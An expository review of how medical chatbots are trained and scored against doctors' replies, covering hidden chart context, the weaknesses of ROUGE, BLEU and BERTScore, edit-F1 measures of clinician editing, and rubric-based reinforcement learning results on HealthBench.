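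In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same rate, 43.8%, in the impression, where the radiologist gives conclusions. They searched for 33 words and phrases, including "stable" and "increased", which don't always refer to an earlier scan, so their figure may be too high.

Hospital discharge summaries written for patients are closer to medical chat. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students checked 100 summaries written by doctors against a short account of each hospital stay. They marked 286 statements that the account didn't support or that contradicted it. Most were probably not mistakes, since the doctors could draw on other notes and on things nobody had written down. The researchers say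 that checking against only part of the record probably inflated the count.

Each such statement, though, trains a model to assert something without a source. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote 2.60 of them per summary after fine-tuning on the 100 original summaries. In a demonstration with a made-up patient, it said to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose with no basis in the account. GPT-4 wrote 0.45 per summary when it had no doctors' summaries to imitate, but it was a stronger model to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

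### Screening the reference answers

Hidden context also affects tests, because a reference answer may contain facts that the tested model never received. While building MedHELM, a collection of 35 benchmarks for medical tasks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that some reference summaries of radiology reports included details from the patient's record that were missing from the model's input.

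Bedi and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the reference answers in the five benchmarks they had adapted from existing datasets. The model flagged answers that seemed to rely on outside information a clinician wouldn't be expected to know. It flagged fewer than 5% of answers in three of the benchmarks and a larger share in the other two, which covered radiology summaries and notes on surgical procedures. But the tested models scored about as well on flagged items as on the rest, and their ranking stayed the same. Bedi and colleagues attribute this to their grading method, in which three model judges consult the reference answer only when necessary.

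This is reassuring about MedHELM's rankings but is only weak evidence about doctors' replies as a target. None of the five screened benchmarks consists of doctors' replies to patients, and the screen didn't cover MedHELM's benchmark based on MedDialog. Training is also stricter than MedHELM's judges, since supervised fine-tuning makes the model predict every word of the reply, including the words that depend on the chart.

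This kind of screen can also catch hidden context only when it appears in the text. It might flag "your kidney tests look fine" but would probably pass a plain "Yes, continue", even though that reply depends on the kidney tests just as much.

### Giving the model the chart

The most direct remedy is to give the model the information the doctor had. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, the two hospital-run systems, which searched the patient's records before drafting, averaged 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.95 for Epic's drafts. Epic's system also received some patient information, and the systems used different models and prompts, so better access to records may explain only part of the gap.

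The researchers had also excluded messages that depended on earlier conversations or attached images that the models couldn't access. Those messages are the hardest cases for premise 2. Even so, all three systems told one patient with prostate cancer to repeat a blood test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. One draft from a hospital-run system mentioned a medication that wasn't in the chart.

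Old records can also include facts the doctor didn't have when replying. One draft used information added to the chart after the patient wrote, although the researchers had told the systems to ignore later entries. They recommend saving a copy of the record as it stands when each message arrives. Without one, developers may train a model on those later entries.

A model with access to only part of a patient's record lacks some of the information the doctor has. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, a study of AI drafts for primary care, the model had access to patients' medications but not their clinic notes. Reviewers found weaknesses in how it gathered information in 37.4% of 139 drafts on non-clerical matters. Some of what a doctor knows, such as how ill the patient looked last week, may never be recorded in the chart.

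Training a model with the chart gives only limited protection if the chart is missing later. Kang and colleagues trained a model with earlier scans and other clinical details, but when they tested it without them, it still used comparative language in 25.8% of impressions. A chatbot on a patient's phone will often have no chart, and access to records can be disputed, as it has been in Utah.

### Removing what the model cannot know

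*VividMed* (2024), a paper on models that read medical images, calls it infeasible for most datasets to supply all the outside information that radiologists used. Its developers instead had a language model delete references to that information from the training reports. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations*, deleting sentences about earlier reports from the training data cut references to those reports by 99.8%, while the model's score for clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%.

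Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the unsupported statements in their 100 summaries by hand. After training on the corrected summaries, Llama 2 made 1.55 unsupported statements per summary, down from 2.60, and left out no more key facts than before. That is a useful gain from a small dataset, but over half of the unsupported statements remained, and the checking took each student more than 30 hours.

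Deleting the stated reason still leaves the decision that depended on it. Without the kidney sentences, the doctors' replies in the example become "Continue" and "Stop", still in the ratio 70 to 30. The model no longer invents a test result, but it gives the wrong advice just as often, and the patient loses the clue that kidney function mattered. Developers could instead discard such examples, if they could identify them from the text, but the model would then have no examples of how to handle a question that patients would still ask.

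### Teaching the model to ask

Fine-tuned models ask far fewer questions than clinicians do. Seegmiller and colleagues closed most of the gap for questions about symptoms with preference training, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to produce the better one. But the clinicians' rate is too low a target for a model that has less information. Clinicians ask for what they can't find in the message or the chart. A model without the chart also has to ask for what is in it. Clinicians' replies contain few such questions, so someone has to write new examples or reward the model for asking.

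Asking delays the answer, and the patient may not know the result. A conditional reply avoids some of the delay by telling the patient to continue if their last kidney test was normal, and to call the clinic today if it wasn't or they don't know. That advice would be safe for all 100 patients in the example, but it could easily lose marks on a test that compared it with the doctor's "Continue".

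## Scoring a chatbot by its likeness to one doctor's reply

Premise 3 is that likeness to one doctor's reply tracks clinical quality. The conditional answer in the kidney example is an exception. How often such exceptions occur depends partly on how the score measures likeness and partly on how closely good doctors' replies resemble one another.

### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE are the oldest similarity scores still in common use. Both compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words. BLEU measures precision, the share of the chatbot's n-grams that also appear in the reference reply. Its usual form, BLEU-4, averages the precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, and lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the chatbot's answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words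 and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Some teams still use the recall form of ROUGE, as *ProMed* (2025) does for answers to clinical cases. Many others report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For ROUGE-1 it works out as

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

where *m* is the number of words the two texts share, *c* is the length of the chatbot's answer and *r* is the length of the reference.

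Suppose a parent writes that their eight-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care, even if the baby seems well. The doctor replies, "You should take your baby to the emergency department now." This ten-word reply is the reference.

One chatbot copies the reference but adds "not": "You should not take your baby to the emergency department now." This advice could kill the baby, but ten of its eleven words are in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 10 / (11 + 10), or 0.95. Another chatbot gives the correct advice in different words: "Any fever at this age is an emergency, so go straight to hospital." Only two of its thirteen words, "emergency" and "to", are in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 2 / (13 + 10), or 0.17, less than a fifth of the first chatbot's score.

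The other word-counting scores have the same problem. The table adds a third chatbot, which changes only the last word of the reference.

| Chatbot's reply | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should not take your baby to the emergency department now. | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| You should take your baby to the emergency department tomorrow. | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
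| Any fever at this age is an emergency, so go straight to hospital. | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-2 and BLEU-4 fall further for "not", because the extra word breaks up runs of words that would otherwise match. But both are higher for "tomorrow" than for "not", and both are zero for the correct reply. The problem with "not" is worse in longer texts. If the chatbot copied a doctor's 200-word reply and added one "not", ROUGE-1 would be 0.998.

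*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) calls simple word matching insufficient for many clinical tasks, because a correct open answer can take many forms. The review *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) says word-matching scores remain in use because they are easy to calculate.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore, the measure used for ChatDoctor, tries to give credit for different words with the same meaning. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on the sentence around it. Words that play similar roles get similar lists. For each word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the chatbot's answer, and the average of these best matches is the recall:

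$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j}\, \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_j)$$

Here **x**ᵢ is the embedding of word *i* in the reference, **y**ⱼ is the embedding of word *j* in the answer, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The program then starts from the answer's words to calculate precision, and combines precision and recall into an F1 score.

This should raise the correct reply's score in the baby example, since "hospital" can match "department" and "straight" can match "now". But it does little to catch the dangerous reply, which adds "not". All ten words of the reference have a close match in that reply, and only one of the reply's eleven words, "not", has no close match in the reference.

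Researchers have tested this weakness by planting errors in medical text. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of spine scan reports, harmless changes to a report's structure cut BERTScore by 11.5%. Reversing a negation cut it by only 6.6%, about the same as an ordinary paraphrase, and naming the wrong part of the spine cut it by 5.3%. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that BLEU and ROUGE-L often fell when a medical report's style changed but its clinical content did not. BERTScore was robust to such changes, but it also fell too little for clinically significant errors.

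*MedMeta* (2026) tested whole conclusions instead of single words. Six model set-ups wrote conclusions from medical studies, once with the real evidence and once with a negated version. BERTScore measured how similar each conclusion was to the published one. With negated evidence, the average score fell from 0.855 to 0.845 for Gemini Flash 2.5, rose slightly for four of the other set-ups, and stayed the same for the sixth. These changes are all about the size of the measurement error, so BERTScore could not separate conclusions based on the real evidence from those based on its opposite.

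Word order can matter as much as word choice. In a clinical note, a sentence about treatment means something different under "plan" than under "history". *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) moved such a sentence from the assessment and plan into the history, and ROUGE-1 did not change because the note still contained the same words. Deleting text at random did lower ROUGE-1, by 0.081, so the score can detect some kinds of damage.

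Similarity scores can still work well when a task has few correct answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) uses ROUGE-1 and BERTScore to grade corrections of errors in clinical text, citing earlier evidence that these scores agree well with experts on that task. If a sentence names the wrong drug, most good corrections will name the same right one and leave the rest alone, whereas a worried parent's question has many more good answers.

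### Do higher scores go with better ratings?

Planted errors are a severe test, because real chatbots rarely copy a doctor's sentence and add a "not". Developers have more reason to care whether experts prefer the higher-scoring answers.

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores with experts' ratings of answers to medical questions. Most questions had two or more reference answers by medical professionals. The English questions concerned skin conditions, wounds, and consumer health topics that people had raised with the US National Institutes of Health. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, had an average correlation of 0.06 to 0.13 with the overall ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BERTScore reached 0.20 to 0.41, depending on the questions, and three large language models used as judges reached 0.34 to 0.43. ROUGE-1 was therefore almost useless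 here, and BERTScore was sometimes about as good as a model judge, though neither BERTScore nor the judges agreed closely with the experts.

BERTScore did much worse at picking the better of two systems. On the consumer questions, it matched the human raters' result in 29% of comparisons, while the large model judges matched it in 62% to 65%. The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap, because Yim and colleagues counted differences under 0.05 as ties and BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow band. Under the same rule, ChatDoctor's 0.004 lead over ChatGPT would be a tie.

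Some of the reference replies contain little to match. In one of the Chinese examples, a patient has tried a spray for two months and then a corn ointment, which made the condition redder and worse. The whole reply, in translation, is "Consider Plantar wart." A chatbot that reached the same diagnosis and also explained the treatment would lose precision with every extra sentence. Additional references may not help much, since BERTScore's correlation with experts was about the same whether Yim and colleagues used the closest reference or the average over all of them.

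A low similarity score can also reflect the scoring method more than the quality of the answers. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Sakib, Chisty and Zhang, 2026) compared answers from three chatbots with public-health web pages on 48 topics. The answers averaged 51.6% for similarity of meaning but only 6.2% for matching medical terms, which the researchers take as evidence that fluent answers can be medically wrong. They are right that "medication" is no substitute for a drug's name and dose, but the 6.2% is not a rate of correct answers. Their program counted "myocardial infarction" as a miss when the page had "heart attack", and in a check on 20 samples it found only 61% of the key terms that people had identified. The web pages also averaged 287 words, and a correct answer need not mention every medical term in them.

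### The best case for automated scores

The strongest evidence for similarity scores comes from Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*. They collected answers from 28 AI systems to 100 patients' questions about hospital stays, such as whether an 88-year-old mother had really needed antibiotics. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on whether it addressed the question and whether it used the hospital note and general medical knowledge properly. The researchers then ranked the systems by these ratings and again by each automated score.

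They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on every pair. When systems were ranked by whether they answered the question, tau with the raters' ranking was 0.56 for BERTScore and 0.44 for ROUGE-1. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.56 means that BERTScore and the raters put about 78% of pairs in the same order. BERTScore is therefore accurate enough to help a developer choose among many systems, and it is much cheaper than having people rate every answer.

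The result depended on good references, which clinicians had written for the test, basing each on particular sentences in the note. When the researchers replaced those answers with the note's key sentences and the question, systems with higher BLEU scores tended to rank lower with the raters (tau = −0.39), and BERTScore's correlation also turned negative. One likely reason is that many of the worst-rated answers rephrased the note without addressing the patient's question.

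The test conditions also suited similarity scores better than most medical chat would. Every system received the note excerpt that the clinician had used, so little context was hidden, and every answer had to fit within 75 words. Premises 1 and 2 were therefore much closer to true than they are for forum or portal replies, and answers could not lose marks for being long.

Even then, the finding is about ranking systems, not judging single answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman, like earlier researchers, observed closer agreement for whole systems than for individual ratings. Averaging over 100 cases evens out chance matches with the clinician's wording, but it also hides rare dangerous answers. If one answer in a hundred told a parent not to take a feverish baby to hospital, and BERTScore fell by 0.05 for that answer, the system's average would fall by only 0.0005.

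The ratings themselves may be weak evidence about such disasters. The three students flagged incorrect or contradictory medical knowledge in only 3.8% of judgements, and all three agreed on whether an answer addressed the question just 40.2% of the time. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest using automated scores to screen systems and keeping expert review for ambiguous or high-risk answers.

### When the reference is wrong

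Scoring a chatbot by its similarity to a reference assumes that the reference is a good answer. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, checked this assumption for a test of 400 questions about the records of 43 hospital patients. Software, not doctors, had written the references from hospital notes, and a physician had made 54 corrections. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited the references for 120 of the questions and rated 44% of the audited entries fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong.

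Stinard did the original audit alone, and had also designed both the benchmark and the system it was meant to test. Two outside physicians later reviewed 100 items and found 61% to 64% of the references defective, which is higher than the original figure. That figure is therefore unlikely to reflect only one person's strictness. These reviews don't measure how often doctors' own replies are wrong, but they show how many references can be defective when nobody has checked most of them.

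Many of the errors came from misreading ordinary clinical language. The software took "history of heart failure" to mean that the heart failure had resolved, but clinicians usually use the phrase for a long-term condition. One reference listed pitting edema, swelling that stays dented after a finger presses it, as absent in a patient whose examination had recorded it in both legs.

Errors in the reference answers penalize good answers. Stinard found that the tested model was correct 59% of the time when the reference was wrong and 46% of the time when the reference was right. The benchmark's automatic grader, which looked for keywords, agreed with the physician on 54.2% of answers. It was too strict 97 times and too lenient 13 times, and most of the overly strict grades came from bad references. Keyword matching also caused errors. An answer saying that a condition was not found in "current"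 records could be counted as a match for "currently active".

Doctors' replies have different faults, but these affect the score in similar ways. If a forum doctor doesn't say when to seek help, a chatbot that adds this advice matches the reference reply less closely.

### Measuring the editing instead of the wording

Two competent doctors may write different replies, a difficulty that better references and better measures of meaning would not remove. The fullest evidence on this comes from the Dartmouth study of one hospital's portal messages by Seegmiller and colleagues, published in January 2026. They estimate a clinician's editing with a measure called edit-F1, which they calculate as follows.

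1. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, a model judge looks in the draft for content that the clinician would not need to rewrite. If it finds some, that counts as a match. If not, the clinician would have to add the sentence.
3. The program removes the matched content from the draft and counts the sentences left over, which the clinician would have to delete.
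4. Recall is the share of the clinician's sentences that have a match. Precision is the number of matches divided by matches plus deletions. Edit-F1 combines the two.

With *M* matches, *A* additions and *D* deletions, the last step gives

$$\text{edit-F1} = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$$

Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, and two of them match sentences in an eight-sentence draft. The clinician would add two sentences and delete six, so edit-F1 is 4 / (4 + 2 + 6), or 0.33. The team interprets this as a one-third reduction in editing, assuming that adding a sentence takes as much effort as deleting one.

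This handles paraphrase much better than ROUGE does. In one example, a clinician asks whether the patient has eaten anything unusual, and the draft asks about recent changes in diet or stress. The two questions share few words, but the clinicians the team consulted considered them a match. An offer to help with problems getting a medication did not match a general invitation to raise "questions or concerns", because the clinician would still have to rewrite it. The team trained a small model on 450 hand-labelled examples to judge matches, and its decisions agreed with the human labels on 96% of another 50.

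Edit-F1 still counts every sentence equally, so leaving out "Thanks for getting in touch" lowers a draft's score as much as leaving out "Call 911 if you faint."

### Three sets of replies

Seegmiller and colleagues compared drafts with three kinds of reference reply. One was a set of 300 replies that 196 clinicians had sent through the portal in the course of their work. For another, four experienced primary care nurses answered 300 real messages. The team paid them $50 for every ten replies, about an hour's work, and asked them to write what they would include if they had unlimited time. The nurses used an online form with a separate box for each of eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and a plan for what to do if things got worse.

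The last set had 100 synthetic messages, which a language model wrote by imitating a few real ones. The team paired them with de-identified charts from real patients so that it could publish the set. A primary care physician answered the messages using the same form.

To find out how much clinicians differ, the team had a physician and two nurses answer the same 40 synthetic messages. It then treated each clinician's reply as a draft for each of the others, which gave six pairings per message and 240 comparisons in all. The average edit-F1 was 0.24.

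On the synthetic messages, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the eight themes, scored 0.26. One small open model scored 0.25 after fine-tuning and further training. Both therefore predicted what a clinician would write about as well as a colleague did, but that doesn't mean their advice was as good as a colleague's. Newer models may score higher, but the clinicians' score of 0.24 doesn't depend on which model the team tested.

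Seegmiller and colleagues did not measure how well clinicians agreed with each other on the replies sent in real time. Models scored lower on these replies, and the best average was 0.15, for models fine-tuned on the hospital's own replies. The researchers suggest this is because clinicians wrote under time pressure, often with standard blocks of text, and because some replies relied on facts scattered through the medical record that the chart summary didn't include.

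### Why good replies differ

In one of the synthetic messages, a patient reported feeling weak and finding everyday activities harder. One clinician asked where the weakness was, whether it came and went, and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure. The clinician asked the patient to book an urgent appointment, and to call 911 if they fainted or became dizzy. Another clinician asked about fever, weight loss, blood in the stool and foods that set off the symptoms. This one also asked the patient to book an appointment, but listed severe vomiting, chest pain and shortness of breath among the reasons to go to the emergency department.

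Both replies are defensible. The message was vague, and the two clinicians were looking for different causes. A chatbot that wrote either reply would score poorly against the other.

Average agreement between the clinicians rose from 0.24 to 0.62 when the team counted only whether two replies covered the same themes. But it was just 0.06 for safety-netting, meaning plans in case things got worse. Some clinicians told the researchers that the benefit of such plans did not outweigh the burden on patients, though others evidently disagreed. Including such a plan can therefore raise or lower a chatbot's score, depending on which clinician wrote the reference.

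Suppose two equally good replies to a message are each one sentence long and have nothing in common. Sixty per cent of doctors write the first and 40% write the second. A chatbot that always gives the first will average 0.60 against randomly chosen references, and one that always gives the second will average 0.40. The difference of 0.20 reflects only how common each reply is among doctors. A chatbot that pasted both sentences together would score highest, at 0.67, although its patients would get two different plans.

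Disagreement between doctors also makes a low score hard to interpret. If one competent clinician's reply scores 0.24 against another's, a chatbot's 0.24 may mean that it gave different but equally good advice, or that it made a serious mistake. More reference replies per message would help show which content most doctors include, but a warning that most of them omit would still lower the chatbot's score.

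If all four sentences of a draft match the clinician's four, edit-F1 is 1. Adding one correct warning that the clinician left out makes the draft better for the patient but lowers edit-F1 to 0.89, because the program counts the warning as something to delete.

### What the models learned from 144,000 replies

Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on 144,000 of the hospital's real exchanges. They used a separate model to label the themes in every draft and reply. The table gives the shares of drafts and replies that asked about symptoms and that included safety-netting. The models' figures are averages over the three models and all three sets of messages.

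| Who wrote the replies | Asked about symptoms | Gave safety-netting |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, in real time | 5% | 3% |
| Paid nurses, real messages | 23% | 7% |
| Paid physician, synthetic messages | 79% | 56% |
| Clinicians, average of the three sets | 36% | 22% |
| Models before fine-tuning | 2% | 18% |
| Models after fine-tuning | 2% | 2% |
| Models after preference training | 29% | 25% |

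The fine-tuned models were trained on replies that clinicians sent during ordinary work. In that setting, clinicians asked about symptoms in 5% of replies and gave safety-netting in 3%, and the models' 2% is close to both figures. The clinicians' averages of 36% and 22% are much higher, but they include replies that the team had paid for and prompted theme by theme. Most of the gap between the models and those averages therefore comes from the training examples, not from a failure to copy them.

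The clearest drawback of copying doctors' replies is the loss of safety-netting. The models included it in 18% of drafts before fine-tuning, and training on real replies nearly eliminated it. Questions about symptoms were rare before fine-tuning and became no more common after it. Preference training increased both safety-netting and questions about symptoms.

These figures may be inaccurate because the labelling model was weaker on safety-netting than on most other themes. Many portal messages concern appointments, refills or test results, so a reply without a warning isn't necessarily negligent. The synthetic messages seem to have been mostly about symptoms, which would explain some of the gap between the nurses' 7% and the physician's 56%. The comparison between 18% and 2% is more reliable because it involves the same models and messages.

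Fine-tuning also made the drafts more like clinicians' replies in ways that may be improvements. Before fine-tuning, 89% of drafts included a medical assessment and 82% included a treatment plan, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues worry that including them so often could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. Fine-tuning cut the drafts' shares to 23% and 26%. On the messages that the paid nurses answered, it raised the share of a draft that the clinician could keep from 7% to 15%. But the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered fell from 26% to 16%.

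Which training scores better depends on the replies used as the reference. On the synthetic messages, preference training raised the score for shared themes from 0.50 to 0.58, but against the replies sent in real time, it lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.59. The extra questions and warnings made the drafts more like the replies a paid physician wrote with a checklist, and less like the ones busy clinicians had sent.

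### When one doctor is the right target

Scoring a chatbot by its likeness to one doctor's reply makes sense when that doctor will edit and send the chatbot's draft. The draft is meant to save the doctor work, and it saves less with each sentence the doctor would change. If a clinician prefers to ask about symptoms before giving advice, a draft that gives advice first is a poor draft for that clinician, even if the advice is sound. The doctor also corrects errors, checks the chart and takes responsibility for the final text, which the score doesn't cover.

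Seegmiller and colleagues had this use in mind, and they conclude that drafting systems should adapt to individual clinicians. The models they tested did not, because their training data pooled the replies of a whole hospital. A system meant to write like a particular doctor would need that doctor's own replies or corrections.

Even for drafting, reducing editing is only part of the aim. Edit-F1 counts deleting a wrong sentence and adding a missing warning as equal work, although the missing warning is probably easier to overlook because the doctor has to notice its absence. Reducing editing also may not save much time. Seegmiller and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which AI drafts reduced clinicians' time only minimally, and their own best models would remove about a quarter of the editing.

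The defence depends on a doctor reading each reply before the patient does. Mao Hongjing's AI double also imitates a named doctor, but it handled about seven consultations a minute, far too fast for him to edit its replies.

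## What models learn from copying doctors, and from explicit criteria

Fine-tuning on real clinicians' replies nearly eliminated safety-netting from the Dartmouth models' drafts. Developers of chatbots that answer patients directly therefore need to know whether copying doctors' replies is the best way to use them. The most useful experiments start with the same model and vary only what it learns from.

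### Doctors' replies or ChatGPT's

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese team that built HuatuoGPT, reported that in preliminary work a model trained only on exchanges between doctors and patients wrote short, badly presented answers and had trouble following varied instructions. They blamed doctors' lack of time, which makes many replies terse and some incoherent. ChatGPT's answers were fuller but often just listed possibilities. The team therefore refined about 96,000 examples from doctors and mixed them with about 130,000 from ChatGPT.

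The team also trained a version on each source alone. The one that learned from doctors asked patients clarifying questions, but its answers were brief and poorly organized. The one that learned from ChatGPT gave detailed suggestions without settling on a diagnosis, and the team compared it to a "non-doctor friend". In the team's examples, the mixed version asked questions only after a round of reinforcement learning. In that round, a language model rated sample answers on several qualities, including accuracy given the real doctor's diagnosis, and the training favored answers with higher ratings. An answer could rate well without repeating any of the doctor's sentences.

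Medical experts preferred HuatuoGPT to the May 2023 version of ChatGPT on 52% of 100 single questions and in 58% of 50 longer consultations. But they preferred GPT-4 to HuatuoGPT on 89.5% of the single questions, so the mix of replies evidently mattered less than the strength of the model.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled comparison in *Quantifying Atomic Knowledge in Self-Diagnosis for Chinese Medical LLMs*. They built a test of 14,048 medical facts, each paired with its negation. For example, the statement that abdominal pain is a common symptom of cancer in the tail of the pancreas is paired with the statement that it is not. A model gets credit only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one, so a model that agrees with everything scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

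Researchers fine-tuned copies of one open model, Baichuan-7B, on different data. Training on 61,400 ChatGPT answers from HuatuoGPT's training set raised the score from 7.65% to 39.41%. Models trained on 69,768 replies by doctors from the same set absorbed little medical knowledge. More data did not necessarily help. In training on 549,326 partly machine-made exchanges from another Chinese chatbot, Chatmed-Consult, the score peaked at 39.29% after the first 20,000 exchanges and then fell.

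Fan and colleagues believe this is because ChatGPT tends to explain its answers, while doctors rarely tell patients the reasons for a diagnosis. A model that copies a reply can't learn reasons the reply leaves out. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a doctor recommends enalapril to a diabetic patient with a blood pressure of 160/90 without saying why that drug suits diabetics. The doctor also says that metformin prevents cancer and prolongs life, which trials have not established.

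The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by adding reasons to the doctors' replies and training again. The starting score of 7.65% is well below what guessing would achieve, so the untrained model must have been agreeing with many statements and their opposites. Fan and colleagues found that this was the most common error in nearly all the models they tested. ChatGPT's answers may have helped partly by teaching the model to say "incorrect". A test of isolated facts also doesn't measure whether a model asks the patient good questions, which was the main thing HuatuoGPT's developers wanted from doctors.

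### How training on a rubric works

Reinforcement learning on a rubric doesn't require the model to predict anyone's words. The model writes several answers to the same message, and a model judge checks each one against the criteria for that case. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, calculate the score as

$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

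where *p*ᵢ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Faults carry negative points. The denominator is the most points an answer could earn, and a score below zero counts as zero.

The training program then compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_j = \frac{S_j - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{sd}(S)}$$

The program adjusts the model to make the words of answer *j* more likely if the advantage *A*ⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much one update can change the model. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. This method is called group relative policy optimization.

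For the parent whose eight-week-old baby has a fever, the rubric might give a reply 10 points for sending the baby to emergency care now, 6 for explaining that any fever at this age is an emergency, and 4 for saying when to call an ambulance. A reply would lose 10 points for advising the parent to delay or stay at home.

| Model's answer | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fever at this age is an emergency, so go straight to hospital. | 16 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
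| You should take your baby to the emergency department now. | 10 | 0.50 | +0.51 |
| You should take your baby to the emergency department tomorrow. | −10 | 0 | −0.95 |
| You should not take your baby to the emergency department now. | −10 | 0 | −0.95 |

The first answer scored 0.17 on ROUGE-1 against the doctor's reply, and the last scored 0.95. The rubric ranks them in the opposite order. Training with the rubric also gives the model practice at avoiding its own bad answers, which copying never does. But the method works only if the answers vary in quality. If all four had told the parent to wait, all would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

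### One model, six ways to train it

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison of copying with rubrics. The researchers used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with detailed rubrics written by physicians. They trained Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of these and tested it on another 1,000.

For some versions, a language model wrote the training rubrics from reference answers. One published example, from a separate dataset, concerns a man with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, the calculated need is 780 units of bicarbonate, but the recommended first dose is about 150 units over four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's separate criteria include using the right formula, recommending about 150 units, and explaining why the first dose is only partial, and a chatbot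 can meet all of them in its own words.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating of the answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

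In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up points.

Copying did worst, but rubrics account for only part of the gap. A model trained with a judge that compared its answers with a reference answer, without a rubric, scored 11.3 points higher than one trained to copy. The comparison was looser than a similarity score because it was based on accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, not wording. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Reinforcement learning alone explains little of the improvement, since the version with an unguided judge reached only 23.9%.

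Smaller gaps in the table are much weaker evidence. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubrics "significantly" beat the rating against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. Elsewhere they report 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up that scored 35.9% in the last row, so a difference of a point or so could easily be chance. By that standard, the physicians' rubrics and those derived from reference answers did equally well.

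Reference answers may also matter less when a better model writes the rubrics. The 32.0% came from rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote without reference answers. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, also without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2%, close to the result for physicians' rubrics.

It isn't clear how much of the expert answers the experts wrote themselves. Gunjal and colleagues call the answers "expert-written" in one sentence and "vetted by licensed clinicians" in the next, and a clinician can vet an answer that another person or a model wrote. In either case, the answers were prepared as ideal answers for a benchmark. A model trained to copy the replies doctors write during ordinary work would probably score lower still.

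### A score that fell almost to zero

Ye and colleagues, at Ant Group, reported a much worse result from copying. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested it on the 1,000 that make up the benchmark's hard section. After supervised fine-tuning on the "ideal" answers that come with most of the conversations, the model's score fell from 0.1988 to 0.0004. Reinforcement learning on the rubrics raised its score from 0.147 to 0.446, above OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.32.

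The two starting scores differ because the experiments used different test conditions. For the copying experiment, the team switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and used Kimi-K2 as the grader. For the rubric experiment, the model reasoned before answering and GPT-4.1 graded it. The grader alone makes a big difference. With reasoning on, the untrained model scored 0.288 when it graded itself, 0.250 when Kimi-K2 graded it and 0.147 when GPT-4.1 did. The sizes of the fall and the rise therefore can't be compared directly, though each experiment used the same grader before and after training.

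A score of 0.0004 also doesn't mean that every answer was worthless, because points lost for faults can cancel points earned. The result is still puzzling, because the smaller model Gunjal and colleagues trained on expert answers scored 20.4% on a broader sample of the same benchmark. Ye and colleagues point to the lack of reasoning steps in the ideal answers. They also saw signs of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning general patterns. After one pass through the data, the model's loss on new examples rose quickly while its loss on the training examples kept falling.

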